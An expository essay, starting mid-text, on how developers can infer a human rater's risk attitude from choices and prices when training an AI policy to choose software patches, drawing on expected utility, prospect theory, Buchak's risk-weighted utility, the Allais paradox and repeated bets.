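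There is no accepted cut-off for any of these checks, and the precision a developer needs depends on the decisions the policy will face. If a rater accepts the bold patch once its chance of success passes somewhere between 65% and 75%, that may be precise enough for a policy that mostly meets patches with a 50% or 95% chance. It would be no help with a patch at 70%. With that precision fixed in advance, the checks lead to one of three verdicts:

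- **Recoverable across formats:** The rater repeats most answers and rarely misses an obvious one. The lotteries separate the attitudes that matter, and simulated raters with the same amount of noise come back with roughly the right attitude. An estimate from one format predicts answers in another about as well as the rater's own consistency allows, and the two formats show no significant conflict.
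- **Recoverable only within a format:** The rater passes the first four checks, and the estimate predicts new answers of the same kind. It fails in the format left out of the fitting, or the rater's choices and prices conflict. The developer can then say how this rater chooses, or how they price, but can't attribute a single attitude to risk to them.
- **Not recoverable from these answers:** At least one of the first four checks fails, or there are too few answers to carry it out. If the rater often contradicts themselves on easy questions or misses obvious ones, more answers of the same kind are unlikely to help. If the lotteries or the simulation are at fault, the developer should change the questions or collect more answers before giving up on the rater.

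## When the answers conflict, which should the model be trained on?

Suppose a rater passes every check except the last, reliably choosing the cautious patch but also reliably putting a higher price on the bold one. The developer can't settle which kind of answer the policy should follow by collecting more of either. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have defended four responses: treating one format as the standard, correcting the answers, keeping the departures from expected utility that seem reasonable, or accepting that the rater had no preference until asked.

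### Single choices as the standard

Freeman and colleagues call a single choice between two options the "gold standard". Economists define a preference as a relation between two things, so one choice between them looks like the most direct way to observe it. Freeman and colleagues therefore treated the price list as the biased measure when 45% of people took a gamble inside the list and only 23% took it as a single choice.

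Defining preference by choices doesn't tell a developer which answers to train on, because someone could define it by prices instead, and then the choices would look biased. Incentives provide a less circular argument for using choices. A person who makes one choice and receives what they chose has no reason to pick the option they like less, even if they violate the independence condition. Prices and lists lack that guarantee. But raters are rarely affected by the patch they pick, so this advantage mostly disappears in AI training.

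A better argument is that the policy's job is to choose. If an agent will pick patches on the rater's behalf, what the rater would have picked seems more relevant than what they would have paid. The difficulty is that a policy usually maximises scores for outcomes, and single choices can imply conflicting scores. Freeman and colleagues describe a person who prefers a sure 3 dollars to an 80% chance of 4 dollars, but prefers a 40% chance of 4 dollars to a 50% chance of 3. With a utility of 0 for nothing, the two choices imply

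$$u(3)>0.8\,u(4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,u(3)<0.4\,u(4).$$

The second inequality is the same as *u*(3) < 0.8 *u*(4), so no utilities satisfy both inequalities. Of the 42 people who made both choices in the experiment, 29% made choices that contradict expected utility in one direction or the other.

Medical researchers settled on a different method, the standard gamble, to measure how bad an illness is. It is a probability equivalent in which people state what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as living with the illness. *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995) calls this the accepted gold standard but argues that a general dislike of gambles distorts the results. Many researchers have since moved to the time trade-off, in which people state how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life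 with the illness. It has a weaker theoretical basis, but it is easier to use and its results look more believable.

### Correcting the answers

Expected utility is usually used both as a guide to what people should do and as a description of how they answer questions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, accept only the first use. They use prospect theory to infer the utilities behind people's answers, then apply expected utility to those utilities.

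Suppose a rater says that a partial repair is exactly as good as a bold patch with an 80% chance of success. Under expected utility, the partial repair has a utility *u* of 0.8. To correct this, assume that the rater compares everything with the partial repair, which stays fixed while the probability varies. A complete repair is then a gain of 1 − *u*, and a broken checkout page is a loss of *u*. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates, the rater treats the 80% chance of a gain as 61% and the 20% chance of a loss as 26%, and counts losses 2.25 times. The two options are equally good when

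$$0.61\,(1-u)=2.25\times 0.26\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\approx 0.51.$$

A policy that uses the raw answer rejects a bold patch with a 60% chance of success, and one that uses the corrected answer accepts it.

The correction depends heavily on what the rater compares the outcomes with. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, give formulas for three possibilities, which here produce these utilities:

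| Point of comparison | Utility of the partial repair |
|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.80 |
| The complete repair, so other outcomes are losses | 0.74 |
| The broken page, so other outcomes are gains | 0.61 |
| The partial repair, so there is one gain and one loss | 0.51 |

Van Osch and colleagues asked participants to value six states of arthritis and got usable answers from 43 of them. They thought the assumption in the last row was the most plausible, but the formula that treats every outcome as a gain brought the standard gamble values closest to the time trade-off values. They suspect that the time trade-off values are themselves too high. If so, a formula's agreement with those values is not evidence that the formula is right.

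Raters also differ too much for one set of averages to correct everyone's answers. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion in 97 students. The middle half weighed losses between 1 and 3.5 times as heavily as gains. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the same stated 80% becomes a utility of 0.70 at the low end of that range and 0.40 at the high end. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* finds that the vast majority of its participants were not swayed when a result was described as a loss. A standard correction for loss aversion would distort those people's answers.

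Individual corrections work better. Students in a study by Lipman and colleagues gave the mildest of three illnesses an average utility of 0.75 by the standard gamble and 0.67 by the time trade-off. After corrections based on each student's own measured weights, the averages were 0.51 and 0.49, no longer significantly different. When the researchers fitted standard formulas to each student, the gap remained, with averages of 0.60 and 0.50. But two formats can agree and still be wrong. The Dutch national value for the same illness is 0.88, and the corrections moved the students' averages further from it, though young, healthy students don't represent the national population.

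A developer may be able to avoid the problem by never offering a sure outcome. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five ways of asking 65 students about health. Prospect theory explained the answers better than expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. The uncorrected answers may therefore be good enough for questions with two gambles.

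### Keeping the reasonable departures

A correction of this kind treats all probability weighting as a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. She argues that a rational person may care more about what happens in the worse cases than expected utility allows, and her theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes room for this. For a gamble with two outcomes and a chance *p* of the better one, the value is

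$$u(\text{worse})+r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})\big].$$

The function *r* describes how much the person cares about a benefit they get only some of the time. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an 80% chance of a complete repair is worth 0.64, so this person prefers a partial repair worth 0.7. Their answers match those of someone who mistakes 80% for 64%, even though they know the chance is 80%.

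The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than a single cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory has to describe both as getting less from a second cup than from the first.

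Maurice Allais published a more famous example in 1953. Most people prefer the first lottery below to the second, and the fourth to the third. In the table, winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning a million dollars 1, and winning 5 million dollars 2.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 5 million | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11 | 0.012 |
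| 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| 1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Only the last column matches both usual preferences. No choice of utilities would make expected utility match both, because the first preference requires 0.10 *u*(5 million) to exceed 0.11 *u*(1 million), and the second requires the opposite.

Critics reply that such a person will refuse free information. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets settles the last two lotteries, and 89 of the tickets pay a million dollars in either. The person values the sure million at 1.00 and the gamble at 0.99, so they take the million. If they learn that the draw has missed those 89 tickets, the gamble becomes a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million, worth 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, and they want to switch. Someone who foresees this knows that learning about the draw would leave them with the same plan as choosing the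 gamble at the start, worth 0.99, so they would pay a little not to find out. It would be odd for a software-repair agent to skip a free test of its patch for this reason.

Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* that shares its title, sets out Buchak's replies. A person can avoid exploitation by settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. If they can't commit themselves, they never really had the option of learning the result and still taking the sure million, so they haven't passed up anything better. Briggs sees costs and benefits on both sides.

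Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise another objection, which is more awkward for a reward model. A sum of money is itself a gamble over how life will go, they argue. The same is true of a repair. Suppose the partial repair's utility of 0.7 is an average over a 70% chance that nobody runs into the remaining fault (worth 1) and a 30% chance that it brings the page down (worth 0). Its risk-weighted value is then 0.7² = 0.49, and the bold patch at 0.64 becomes the better choice. Expected utility is 0.7 under either description. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that realistic assumptions about what money brings can preserve the usual preferences, and that people in thought experiments treat the prizes as final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find problems with both answers. Developers can't treat finished repairs as final outcomes, so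 they would have to decide how far into the future to describe each outcome before applying the theory.

Not everyone who departs from expected utility has Buchak's reasons for it. She cites a small study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people showed Allais's pattern in choices about health. Of the seven who explained both of their choices, two gave reasons that fit her theory, two gave reasons that fit a shifting sense of what counts as a loss, and three gave a mix of both. Developers who want to keep reasonable caution and discard the rest would therefore have to ask raters to explain their answers.

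### Preferences made on the spot

All three approaches assume that the rater already has an attitude to risk. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Paul Slovic, among others, for the view that people construct their preferences to suit each situation. If that is right, a developer who picks a format is partly deciding what the rater will prefer, and neither the rater's choice nor the rater's price is a distorted report of an underlying preference.

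The view explains why researchers have struggled to find a format whose results match those of the others. But noise can produce many apparent conflicts between people's choices and the prices they give. Construction also has limits, since no sensible format would make raters prefer a guaranteed broken page to a guaranteed repair. The view is most plausible for close or unfamiliar trade-offs, which include many of the decisions that developers want help with.

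Developers would then need a reason other than accuracy for choosing their format. They could show raters their conflicting answers and train on what the raters say after thinking it over. Even Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their formulas only where interactive sessions to correct the biases aren't possible.

People do revise their choices, but not always towards expected utility. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted with their reversals changed their answers, but only under pressure. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to choose between Allais's gambles and then to say which of two prepared arguments was more logical, one defending expected utility and the other defending the usual Allais preferences. Buchak reports that in one experiment 40% of people had the Allais preferences but 80% endorsed the argument for them. In another, which described the options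 more qualitatively, about 40% again had those preferences and 50% endorsed the argument.

The drop from 80% to 50% suggests that even a considered judgement depends on how someone asks for it. Developers should therefore show raters both of their answers in neutral words, vary which comes first, and let them keep both. If most raters give up the high price for the bold patch and call it a mistake, the developer has a good reason to train on choices. If they defend their caution by pointing to the worst case, correcting for it would override a view they hold on reflection. If they stand by both answers, the developer has to decide which to train on, and should at least record having made that decision.

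### One gamble or a hundred

Raters usually judge a patch as if the agent will install it only once, but a deployed system may take the same gamble thousands of times. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred of these bets.

A hundred flips win $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Samuelson nevertheless proved that accepting the series was inconsistent with expected utility if his colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. After 99 flips, he would refuse the last one. Knowing that, he would also refuse the 99th, and so on back to the first.

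The colleague's answer makes more sense if he counts losses 2.25 times and looks only at the total. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.50 dollars. Two bets together are worth

$$0.25\times 400+0.5\times 100-0.25\times 2.25\times 200=37.50\text{ dollars},$$

because a win usually covers a loss. If a rater's caution about one patch comes from dwelling on a single loss that others would offset, a policy that copies it a thousand times will turn down gambles that the rater would accept as a package.

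This depends on the bets being independent. If one coin flip decides all hundred bets, the colleague faces a single bet to win 20,000 dollars or lose 10,000. The table shows how someone who values every dollar equally, but follows Buchak's theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*², would value the whole series. They would refuse any one of the hundred bets on its own, because it is worth −25 dollars to them.

| How the hundred bets turn out | Average total | Chance of losing money | Risk-weighted value |
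|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each | 5,000 dollars | 1 in 2,300 | About 4,150 dollars |
| A 10% chance that one coin settles them all, otherwise separate coins | 5,000 dollars | About 1 in 20 | About 2,900 dollars |
| One coin for all | 5,000 dollars | 1 in 2 | −2,500 dollars |

Copies of one AI system are likely to fail for the same reasons. If the bold patch fails because the agent misunderstands a common payment library, it will fail in every shop that uses the library, so installing it widely increases the possible loss without making that loss less likely.

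Separate failures don't always justify taking the risk either. If a hundred shops have a hundred different owners, each owner takes the risk once, and an owner whose page breaks gains nothing from the repairs elsewhere. The total matters to the developer, but the rater's caution about a single patch may be right for each owner. And if a failure can close a shop for good, repetition makes things worse, since a shop that takes a 1% risk of closure a hundred times has a 63% chance of closing.

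When asking about a patch, developers could tell raters how many times the agent will install it, whether the failures would happen together, and who would suffer from them. Raters can't supply the chance of a shared failure, so developers would have to estimate it first.
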